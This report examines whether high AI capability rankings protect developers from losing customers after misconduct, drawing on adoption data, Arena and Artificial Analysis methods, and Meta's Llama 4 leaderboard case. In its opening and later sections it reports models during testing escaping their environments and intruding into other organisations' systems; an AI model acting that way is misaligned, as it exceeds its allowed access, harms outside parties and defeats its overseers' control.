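# Do AI Capability Rankings Protect Developers from the Consequences of Misconduct?

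## What would it mean for a ranking to protect a developer?

Several organisations rank AI models by capability, and the companies that build the models compete for the top places. In July 2026 two of the leading companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), disclosed that models they were testing had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Ten days later Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's, which involved three organisations. Businesses went on paying both companies. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, by the finance company Ramp, which processes card and bill payments for American firms, found that 39.5% of those firms were paying OpenAI and 41% were paying Anthropic in May. By October the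 shares were 40.6% and 44.8%, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

The absence of a visible loss does not show that a developer's high rank prevented one. Buyers may want the best model and forgive its maker a good deal, but the same figures would appear if most buyers had barely noticed the intrusions, had noticed but could not easily leave, or had left in some numbers while newcomers more than replaced them.

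### Rankings, incidents and two kinds of trust

A capability ranking, or leaderboard, is a public list of AI models ordered by measured performance. Two well-known examples are Arena, which uses votes from people who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines scores from a set of tests. Developers cite their rank when they launch a model, journalists use rankings to report who is ahead, and engineers use them to decide which models to try.

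A higher-ranked model does not always sell more, however. The economist Fradkin (2025) noted in *Demand for LLMs* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% on a coding test where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9%. Claude also cost more, at $3 per million tokens (the word fragments developers charge by) against $1.25. Claude was still used more on the marketplace Fradkin studied, although Google was limiting access to the Gemini model for part of that time.

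A conduct incident is a publicly known event in which a model or its developer acted harmfully, deceptively or against accepted rules. Poor performance on a task does not count. Some incidents involve harmful output, as when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts in July 2025. In others, agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) act outside their limits, as in the July 2026 intrusions.

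Company decisions that outsiders dispute are hard to score. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to open its models to every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Part of the public regards that refusal as good conduct. Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp then rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, a record monthly gain according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* The timing alone doesn't show whether the dispute won customers, lost customers, or made no difference.

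Buyers can place two separate kinds of trust in a supplier. Competence trust is the belief that the supplier can do the job. Integrity trust is the belief that it will behave acceptably, even when nobody is checking. A firm that gives a coding agent access to its servers needs both, because the agent has to fix the bug and leave alone any passwords it finds.

A ranking is mainly evidence about a developer's competence, while an incident is mainly evidence about its integrity but can also show competence. For example, Fortune reported that OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A buyer could reasonably trust the company's controls less after this and think its models more skilled. Sales might then stay level even though trust in the company's conduct had fallen a lot.

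### The shield effect as a testable claim

The shield effect is the hypothesis that a developer loses less from a given conduct incident because its models rank high. Loss has to mean a shortfall against what would otherwise have happened:

loss = sales expected without the incident − actual sales

So an incident can hurt a developer that is still growing. Suppose a company was on course to go from 40% of businesses to 46%, but reached only 43% because of an incident. Its chart shows a gain of three points, even though the incident left its share three points lower than it would have been. Nobody observes the 46%, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from having to estimate it.

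If a high rank protects developers, high-ranked developers should lose less than low-ranked ones from similar incidents. A developer should also lose less from similar incidents as its own rank rises, for example from tenth place to second. Winning customers back should depend more on releasing a better model than on apologizing or fixing what went wrong.

Comparing developers with one another is a weaker test than following one developer over time, because high-ranked developers also tend to be bigger, better known and more deeply built into their customers' software. Any of these could reduce what a developer loses after misconduct. Following one developer removes the differences that stay fixed, but a developer that climbs the rankings usually grows as well, and few have had two comparable incidents at very different ranks.

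The timing of a recovery is weak evidence that a launch caused it, because developers release better models several times a year and almost any recovery will fall close to a launch. Fradkin found that demand for a new model jumps at release and settles within a few weeks, so a recovery caused by a launch should appear as a step in weekly data. The step would support the shield effect only if it included customers who had left over the incident, and not just the people who usually try a new model.

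### Other reasons a developer might lose nothing

The simplest alternative is that buyers do not care how a supplier behaves. A developer in tenth place would then lose nothing either.

Customers may also care about misconduct but find it hard to switch. A firm that has built its products around one model must rewrite and retest them in order to move. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic and found groups of early users who stayed with a model far longer than later arrivals did. It concluded that once a model fits a task, switching becomes "costly, both technically and behaviorally". But many firms already have a second supplier. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic use both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched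 from another vendor. A firm with both accounts can move a good part of its work without signing a new contract. The difficulty of switching is therefore probably a bigger reason to stay for firms with deeply embedded agents than for firms that pay for a few chat subscriptions.

A third possibility is that every strong supplier has had an incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, so a buyer who wants both a leading model and a clean record has few options. This is close to the shield effect, since buyers would still be using the ranking to determine which suppliers count as alternatives. The two explanations could be distinguished if one top developer had no incidents, because buyers who had lacked an alternative would switch to it, while buyers who forgive a high-ranked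 developer would stay with their current supplier.

Buyers may also think an incident does not affect them when it causes third-party harm, meaning harm to people or organisations that are not the developer's customers. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, took nothing from a bank that uses ChatGPT to summarise documents, so the bank may see no reason to act.

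Finally, market growth can hide the loss. Ramp (2026) reports that the share of businesses on Ramp that pay for any AI rose by 12.1 percentage points to 55.9% in the year to September 2026. In a market growing that fast, a developer can lose many customers and still end up with more than it had. Growth in spending hides less than growth in customer numbers, as Kharazian found that total AI spending rose only 1.65% in October.

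These explanations lead one to expect different things:

| If the reason is that… | …one should find |
|---|---|
| buyers do not care | no loss at any rank, even where leaving is easy |
| switching is costly | losses among firms with a second supplier or an expiring contract, and few elsewhere |
| every strong supplier has had an incident | losses once a leading rival has a clean record |
| buyers feel untouched | losses when the harm falls on customers, even for a top-ranked developer |
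| growth hides the loss | departures among existing customers, behind a rising total |
| a high rank protects | smaller losses at high rank than at low rank, with the other conditions equal |

Isolating a ranking's shield effect requires comparing two developers far apart in rank that have had similar incidents affecting similar groups of people. Researchers would track each developer's existing customers before and after its incident, and compare the change with that at a developer of similar rank with no incident. The shield effect is the low-ranked developer's loss minus the high-ranked developer's loss, each measured relative to its comparison developer. The result would be most convincing among customers who could easily switch to another developer.

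Any before-and-after study of this market assumes, as Fradkin states, that nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures within about ten days of each other, so neither company can serve as an unaffected comparison for the other.

Ramp's published figures may also miss customer losses at smaller developers. In September 2026, 0.3% of businesses on Ramp paid the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 0.2% paid the French developer Mistral, or roughly 250 and 170 firms in a sample of 85,000. If a fifth of DeepSeek's customers left, its share would fall by about 0.06 percentage points, less than the tenth of a point to which Ramp rounds.

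### What the data sources measure and miss

The business adoption rate is the share of businesses in a sample that paid a given developer at least once in a given month. Ramp calculates it for more than 85,000 American firms from merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills. Ramp acknowledges that the rate misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that it also misses AI features built into other software. Ramp's customers are not typical either. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that firms which choose its platform may be more likely than others to buy AI. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares Ramp's 55.9% with the 19.8% that the US Census Bureau found in a nationally representative survey in the spring. The bureau asked about use in the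 previous two weeks, so the gap reflects different questions as well as different firms.

The larger weakness for studying scandals is that the adoption rate counts every paying firm equally. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data. The median firm that pays for AI spends about $16 per employee per month, and the top 1% spend about $10,200. Thousands of small firms could therefore leave in disgust with little effect on revenue. If a few dozen heavy users left, revenue could fall substantially while the adoption rate hardly changed.

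Share of spend, the fraction of all money spent on AI models that goes to one developer, fills part of this gap. Among firms that use Ramp's token-tracking product, OpenAI's share of token spending fell from 44.2% in the week ending 25 September to 35.1% in the week ending 23 October, while its adoption rate stayed at 40.6%. But single weeks can mislead too. Those figures imply that OpenAI's token sales to these firms fell by about 14% between the two weeks, while Kharazian's monthly totals show that they rose 2.1% from September to October.

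Ramp also changed its method in mid-2026. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put OpenAI at 32.3% of businesses in April. The next release put it at 39.5% in May and described that as a decline of 0.1 points, so the new method had raised the April figure by about seven points. Joining the two series would therefore show a false jump in OpenAI's share of businesses just before the July intrusions.

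OpenRouter, which covers a different population, passes developers' requests to whichever of several hundred models they select and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Developers reach all the models through one interface, so changing supplier takes little effort. If buyers care about conduct and only the effort of switching keeps them from leaving a supplier, departures should appear first on OpenRouter.

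Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, note that OpenRouter's data leave out enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. Fradkin adds that the data exclude developers' own apps, such as ChatGPT, and lean towards programming and role-play with fictional characters. The data also do not record why users choose a model. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that users accept high prices when a model is much better "or has a trust advantage", but traffic records cannot distinguish between these reasons.

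The populations these rankings measure can differ sharply. On OpenRouter, spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. Two days into that week, Ramp published August figures showing Anthropic four points ahead in adoption. Marshall (2026) compares the two in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* and observes that neither covers large enterprises well. Many of those buy through negotiated contracts or cloud marketplaces, or track their spending with software other than Ramp's.

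For the general public, the usual sources are Apptopia and Sensor Tower, which estimate how many people download and use mobile apps. According to Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?*, some 225,000 apps share their true figures, and the company uses these and hourly app-store data to model the figures for every other app. Apptopia gives a margin of error of 20% for absolute values and claims better accuracy for trends. Sensor Tower starts from a consumer panel and app-store data, and also adjusts the results with models. Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) points out that the firm can only estimate such numbers. A large swing over several weeks is worth taking seriously, particularly if both firms find it, but a dip of a few per cent on the day after a scandal is not. Neither firm's app estimates include business customers who use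 a model through its API.

Of these sources, only surveys can record buyers' own reasons. Their samples are often small and change from one round to the next. The technology news site VentureBeat based its August 2026 figures on 169 self-selected respondents at organisations with at least 100 employees. Microsoft was the leading platform for running agents in the spring, Anthropic in June, and Microsoft again in July. In August, only 11% of those who named a main platform named Anthropic. Marshall attributes the changes of leader to changes in the sample, so Anthropic's fall may not reflect a reaction to the July disclosures. Respondents may also overstate their principles, since they give up nothing by saying that conduct matters.

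Company filings are backed by law and give revenue for all customers at once. But they come out quarterly at best, and only from companies that sell shares to the public or are about to. They also list risks to warn investors, so a warning is poor evidence that the harm has occurred. Nolan reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus says the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, but this doesn't establish that any customer did. The filing also describes some problems that have already occurred. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document says little about the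 risks to anyone other than investors, and an incident that hurts only outsiders may not affect the accounts at all.

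## How are the rankings made, and what happens to a developer that games them?

A high rank can protect a developer only if buyers believe the ranking. Arena and Artificial Analysis rank models in very different ways, and critics say large developers can exploit Arena's method in particular. In the best-known case, Meta reached second place on Arena in April 2025 with a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download.

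### From blind votes to a score

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project from the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Arena also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model identify itself, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

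Arena voters who dislike a company cannot punish it with their votes, because they do not know which answer came from its model. A scandal should therefore barely change a developer's Arena score unless the developer also changes the model, so a steady rank after an incident is not evidence that people have forgiven the company.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from paired contests. Every AI model gets a rating, and its chance of beating another depends only on its lead, d, in rating points:

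chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 3 points, 10^(−3/400) is about 0.983, so the higher-rated model should win 1/1.983, or about 50.4% of votes. A 50-point lead gives about 57%, and a 100-point lead about 64%. A computer finds the ratings by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes as likely as possible, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss.

The site originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most AI models stay the same after release. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, gave this reason for switching to Bradley–Terry in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Developers can still change a model without changing its name, so the group began to rate dated versions separately. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 were rated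 49 points apart, but LMSYS could not tell whether the model had got worse or the voters had changed.

Many differences in rank are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In an example released with its ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* put OpenAI's o3 fourth, with 1,079 points and a 95% confidence interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, running from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. By that rule, o3 could have ranked anywhere from second to ninth among the ten models in the example.

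The length and formatting of answers also affect how people vote. When Arena adjusted its scores for both, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by training it to write in a style voters like, whether or not its answers are more accurate.

### A weighted average of tests

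Artificial Analysis gives every model the same set of tasks and averages the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index, in four categories that count equally:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | long business projects (15%), workflows across office software (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
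| Coding | changes to open-source software (15%), command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | scientific command-line tasks (15%), problems with exact answers (10%) |
| General | factual knowledge (15%), difficult reasoning and knowledge questions (10%) |

Programs check some of the answers and other AI models grade the rest. A developer can't top this index by appealing to voters, but it can train its models for the kinds of task the tests contain. Artificial Analysis keeps some tasks private to make this harder. In a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), private tests brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

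Conduct counts for little in the index. In the test of office workflows, a model that breaks a rule it has to follow scores zero on that task, but the whole test makes up 5% of the index. Another 5% depends on how rarely the model makes up an answer when it does not know one. A model that broke into another company's servers during its developer's own testing would lose no points for it.

The index may even put a cautious developer at a slight disadvantage. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety filters sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still came first with 64.9 points, almost five ahead of any other company's best model. It would probably have scored slightly higher without the filters.

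First place changed hands at least three times between early August and mid-November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led on 6 August, according to Artificial Analysis. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, according to the newsletter archive The Code. Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* that Google's model took first place on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. By 18 November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in second place.

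Buyers probably care more about whether a developer belongs to the leading group than whether it ranks first. First place can change hands within weeks, faster than most companies can change suppliers, so it would protect a developer only briefly. The leading group changed much less over the autumn. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that competition was moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness. A buyer who leaves a badly behaved leader therefore gives up less capability than before.

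Anyone who compares a developer's sales with its rank over time also has to allow for changes in the tests. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 63 points, and the September leaders had 53. The top score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised several tests, not because the models had become worse. Rank within one version of the index is a safer measure than the score.

### The dispute over private testing

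*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large developers. It combined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena also has a financial interest, since it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

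Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and decide what to release. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. The small developer Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

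Testing many variants and publishing the best raises the expected score even when the variants are equally good, because each measured score contains some luck. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about two. A developer that publishes the best of 27 variants therefore gains about 20 points if the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and about 60 if the standard deviation is 30.

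The size of the advantage therefore depends on how much the variants' scores differ, and outsiders do not know how much Meta's differed. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage and reported two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and predicted that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

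New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from a real difference between variants, such as a friendlier style that voters prefer. LMArena considers the second part legitimate, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument holds if the developer then sells the variant that won, and if what voters like is also what customers need.

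Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't address the complaint that a developer allowed to enter two copies and publish only one can keep the higher score, which in this case was 17 points higher and enough to pass four competitors.

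The second complaint was about unequal access to data. Each battle gives a developer a real user's prompt and often a judgement on its model's answer, and both are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) received 29.7% between them. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka.

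To see how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model with Arena-like questions, but it didn't measure how many places a developer would gain on the real leaderboard.

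One disagreement, over the share of open models on the leaderboard, is smaller than it looks. LMArena accused the paper of putting that share at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

### What Arena has changed

Since July 2025 Arena has given more weight to battles between models that appear less often. That September it began to filter out people with abnormal voting patterns and to mark a model's score "preliminary" if Arena had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that disappeared from battles without notice, compared with 47 on the official list.

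Other rules cover differences between the model tested and the model released. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score shortly before public release to confirm in writing that the two models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, but the current policy omits that permission.

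Arena has not adopted the reform that Singh and colleagues considered most important, a ban on withholding scores. They also proposed limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they do not want. A high Arena rank is better evidence about the released model than it was in early 2025, but it can still reflect the number of attempts a developer made.

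### The Llama 4 case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. Meta's announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, advertised the model's ratio of performance to cost "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a free model seem about as good as the best paid ones.

Researchers reading Meta's documentation then noticed that the version on Arena was not the one people could download. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that the small print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena responded within days, saying in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The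 Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that by 11 April it ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the models ahead of it had been available for some time.

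Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions. But the people the announcement was meant to persuade could not tell from the name that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Meta's conduct went further than tuning a released model to do well on benchmarks, which critics later accused xAI of doing with Grok 4, because users of a tuned model at least get the model that earned the score.

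Arena changed its rules but did not exclude Meta. It added Meta's Muse Spark to the text leaderboard on 9 April 2026, a year after the affair. Later that year, Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranked tenth of 69 models on Arena's agent leaderboard, which uses signals such as user approval and failed commands instead of blind votes. Muse Wonder Full was two points behind Claude Opus 5 and one ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Meta's new models had returned it to a place near the top, though a good rank does not show that customers trusted the company again.

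Meta also changed the leadership of its AI work. In June 2025 it bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI laboratory. Disappointment with its model might be enough to explain these changes.

The effect on usage is harder to establish. People can run Llama on their own machines without paying Meta, and a company that replaced it there would not show up in Ramp's or OpenRouter's data.

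### Deception or a weaker model?

The fall from second place to 32nd reflects how much Arena's voters liked two different models. The voters did not know which answers came from Meta, so they were not punishing it. Any penalty has to appear in what people did once they knew about the deception.

In principle, the total shortfall in usage has two parts:

loss from weakness = usage expected at 2nd place − usage expected at 32nd place

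loss from deception = usage expected at 32nd place − actual usage

One could estimate the second part by comparing Maverick with other open-weight models of similar rank, price and age whose developers had no scandal. If developers on OpenRouter used Maverick about as much as they used those models, the deception lost Meta few customers beyond those it would have lost by reporting the true score. If they used it much less, distrust is a likely reason. The estimate would be rough, because rank predicts usage poorly even without a scandal, as Fradkin's figures for Claude and Gemini showed.

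Timing does little to separate the effect of the deception from the effect of the model's weakness, because anyone could download Maverick at launch and find its weaknesses, and the mismatch became public within days. Evidence from Meta's later models would be more useful. Developers who left only because they found Llama 4 weak would probably return once Meta offers a better model that they can test themselves. Those who no longer trust Meta would probably use its new models less than equally ranked rivals and give less weight to scores that Meta reports itself. A case where a developer manipulated a ranking but released a model as good as advertised would be better still, since any loss could then come only from the deception.

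Llama 4's weakness probably hurt it more than doubts about Meta's honesty did. The Decoder reported that the models did well on standard tests but had trouble with very long texts. Meta's announcement had promoted a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of more than 10 million tokens for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Customers with long documents had reason to choose another model regardless of whether they trusted Meta.

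The case is also a poor test of the shield effect, because Meta lost its high rank as soon as the misconduct came out and faced the criticism with a model in 32nd place. Buyers also had a selfish reason to react, since the misleading score was for the product they were choosing. By contrast, a developer whose agents break into a stranger's servers keeps its rank, and its customers may have lost nothing.

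## Why would a buyer treat a high rank as a reason for trust?

A capability ranking measures skill, but buyers may also take a high rank as a sign that a developer behaves well. They would then trust a top-ranked developer's integrity more than its conduct justifies, and might lose less of that trust after an incident. Experiments in economics and psychology suggest several reasons why buyers could think this way. None of the experiments involved people choosing AI models, so they are a better basis for predictions about this market than for conclusions.

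### Products that buyers cannot judge

Economists call a product a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needs only a small adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the engine, the car runs, and the owner cannot tell that the cheap repair would have been enough. A seller can cheat such a buyer by supplying too little, supplying too much, or charging for work it did not do.

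Buyers of AI face similar problems. A firm may pay for the most expensive model when a cheaper one would work as well, or miss an error in a summary because nobody reread the original. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that companies selling access to models have significant incentives to exploit buyers who cannot check what they receive, and that many small sellers have less reputation to lose. A buyer who worries about this has a reason to prefer a prominent developer, and a high rank makes a developer prominent. Rankings should matter less for work that buyers can test themselves, such as code that either runs or fails.

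Conduct is even harder to inspect. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that economists also use the term "credence goods" for products whose buyers care how the seller made them. A shopper who wants dolphin-friendly tuna cannot tell from the taste how the fishermen caught it. Similarly, a bank cannot tell from a model's summaries whether the developer kept its test agents under control.

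Dave and colleagues describe benchmark scores as proxies for capabilities that buyers cannot assess directly. In their simulated market, buyers weigh published scores against their own experience, and in the later rounds safety counts for less in the benchmarks than in what buyers need. The researchers built both features into the simulation, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

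The 2011 paper also tested what keeps sellers of credence goods honest, in an experiment where 936 participants played buyers and sellers. To see why a seller might cheat, suppose a high-quality version sells for 8 and costs the seller 6, while a low-quality version sells for 4 and costs 2. An honest sale of either version earns the seller 2. A seller who charges for high quality but supplies low quality earns 8 − 2 = 6, and a buyer who needed high quality gets nothing of value.

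Dulleck and colleagues varied four conditions in all 16 combinations:

- liability: sellers had to supply quality good enough for the buyer's need
- verifiability: sellers had to charge for the quality they actually supplied
- reputation: buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- competition: buyers could choose among several sellers

In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but verifiability and reputation made little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers who faced no liability still often supplied too little.

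Buyers in this experiment knew a seller's reputation only from their own past dealings, so public information might discipline sellers better. The result still gives buyers a reason to rely more on contracts than on reputation. But contracts probably do less about harm to third parties, because a customer negotiating compensation for its own losses has little reason to bargain for strangers.

Buyers would use a ranking to estimate a model's skill because models are hard to judge, but that doesn't explain why a score for skill should reassure them about the developer's conduct.

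### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike found in 1920 that people who rate someone highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for 137 aviation cadets, all rated by one judge. Ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

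Correlations like these cannot prove a halo effect, because intelligent cadets might really have had better characters. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) removed that possibility by having 118 students judge the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who answered interview questions on video. Half the students saw him give warm, respectful answers, and half saw him give cold, distrustful ones. On an eight-point scale, liking for him averaged 5.48 among students who saw the warm answers and 3.18 among those who saw the cold ones.

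The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, and most of those who saw the cold one found it irritating. About half the first group liked his accent, compared with very few of the second. To check that he had not just smiled more in one video, the researchers showed both to 34 other students without sound, and their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two videos.

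Most students denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview believed the reverse, that his accent and appearance had made them like him less. Buyers could be equally mistaken about themselves, so a survey in which they deny that rank affects their view of a developer's conduct would not establish whether it does.

Companies benefit from halo effects too. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, describes how Fortune ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, after Dell's results had weakened, commentators blamed complacency and hubris, although the company had been looking for new markets since the late 1990s. Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, found that past financial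 results heavily influenced Fortune's ratings of large companies.

A series of experiments by Barry Staw, which Rosenzweig summarises, comes closest to the case of an AI ranking. Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, when all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change, so the feedback alone had changed how they saw their group's behaviour. However, cohesion and communication plausibly help a group perform, while honesty is less closely tied to performance, so a high score might do less for a developer's reputation for honesty.

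Rosenzweig argues that people rely on concrete numbers when they have to judge vague qualities, such as a company's culture. A halo from a high rank should therefore help a developer most when its conduct is open to interpretation. For example, it should affect whether buyers think Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon more than whether they believe Grok praised Hitler, which is a question of fact. Researchers could test this by giving buyers identical accounts of an incident and changing only the developer's rank. If rank creates a halo, people should also judge a developer's old incidents more harshly after it falls in the rankings.

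### Mistakes and dishonesty

Research on repairing trust suggests a limit to what a high rank can do. *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports two studies of how apologies and denials affect trust after an alleged violation. Apologies worked better when the violation concerned competence, and denials worked better when it concerned integrity. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explained in a WashU piece of the same name that people give a breach of integrity more weight than any later show of repentance.

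The likely reason is that people draw different conclusions from a mistake than from a dishonest act. A skilled accountant can make one bad mistake and still be skilled, but many people would think that an accountant who commits one fraud was never honest. Good work afterwards therefore repairs trust in competence much more easily than trust in integrity.

This counts against the simplest version of the shield effect. A top rank is further evidence of a developer's competence, so it does little for a developer that people think is dishonest. It helps much more if people see the incident as a mistake, because evidence of competence restores trust in that case.

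The July 2026 intrusions may have been a failure of competence, if OpenAI and Anthropic tried to contain their models and failed, or a failure of integrity, if they accepted too much risk to outsiders. Meta's use of the Llama 4 score is harder to call a mistake, since somebody chose which score to advertise. If the reasoning is right, high-ranked developers should recover faster from accidents than from deceptions.

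Denial is a risky strategy for an AI developer. Kim and colleagues compared how people reacted to statements about alleged violations, but a developer has to expect more evidence to come out. If its models broke into another firm's systems, for example, it cannot control what that firm finds in its own logs.

### A choice that is easy to defend

The employee who chooses a supplier has to answer for the choice if it goes wrong. The top-ranked model is easy to justify to a manager because the ranking is public and other companies chose the model too. An employee who picks a lower-ranked model because its developer behaves better has more to explain if the model fails.

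Such an employee might compare suppliers by the blame they can expect:

expected blame = chance of failure × blame if it fails

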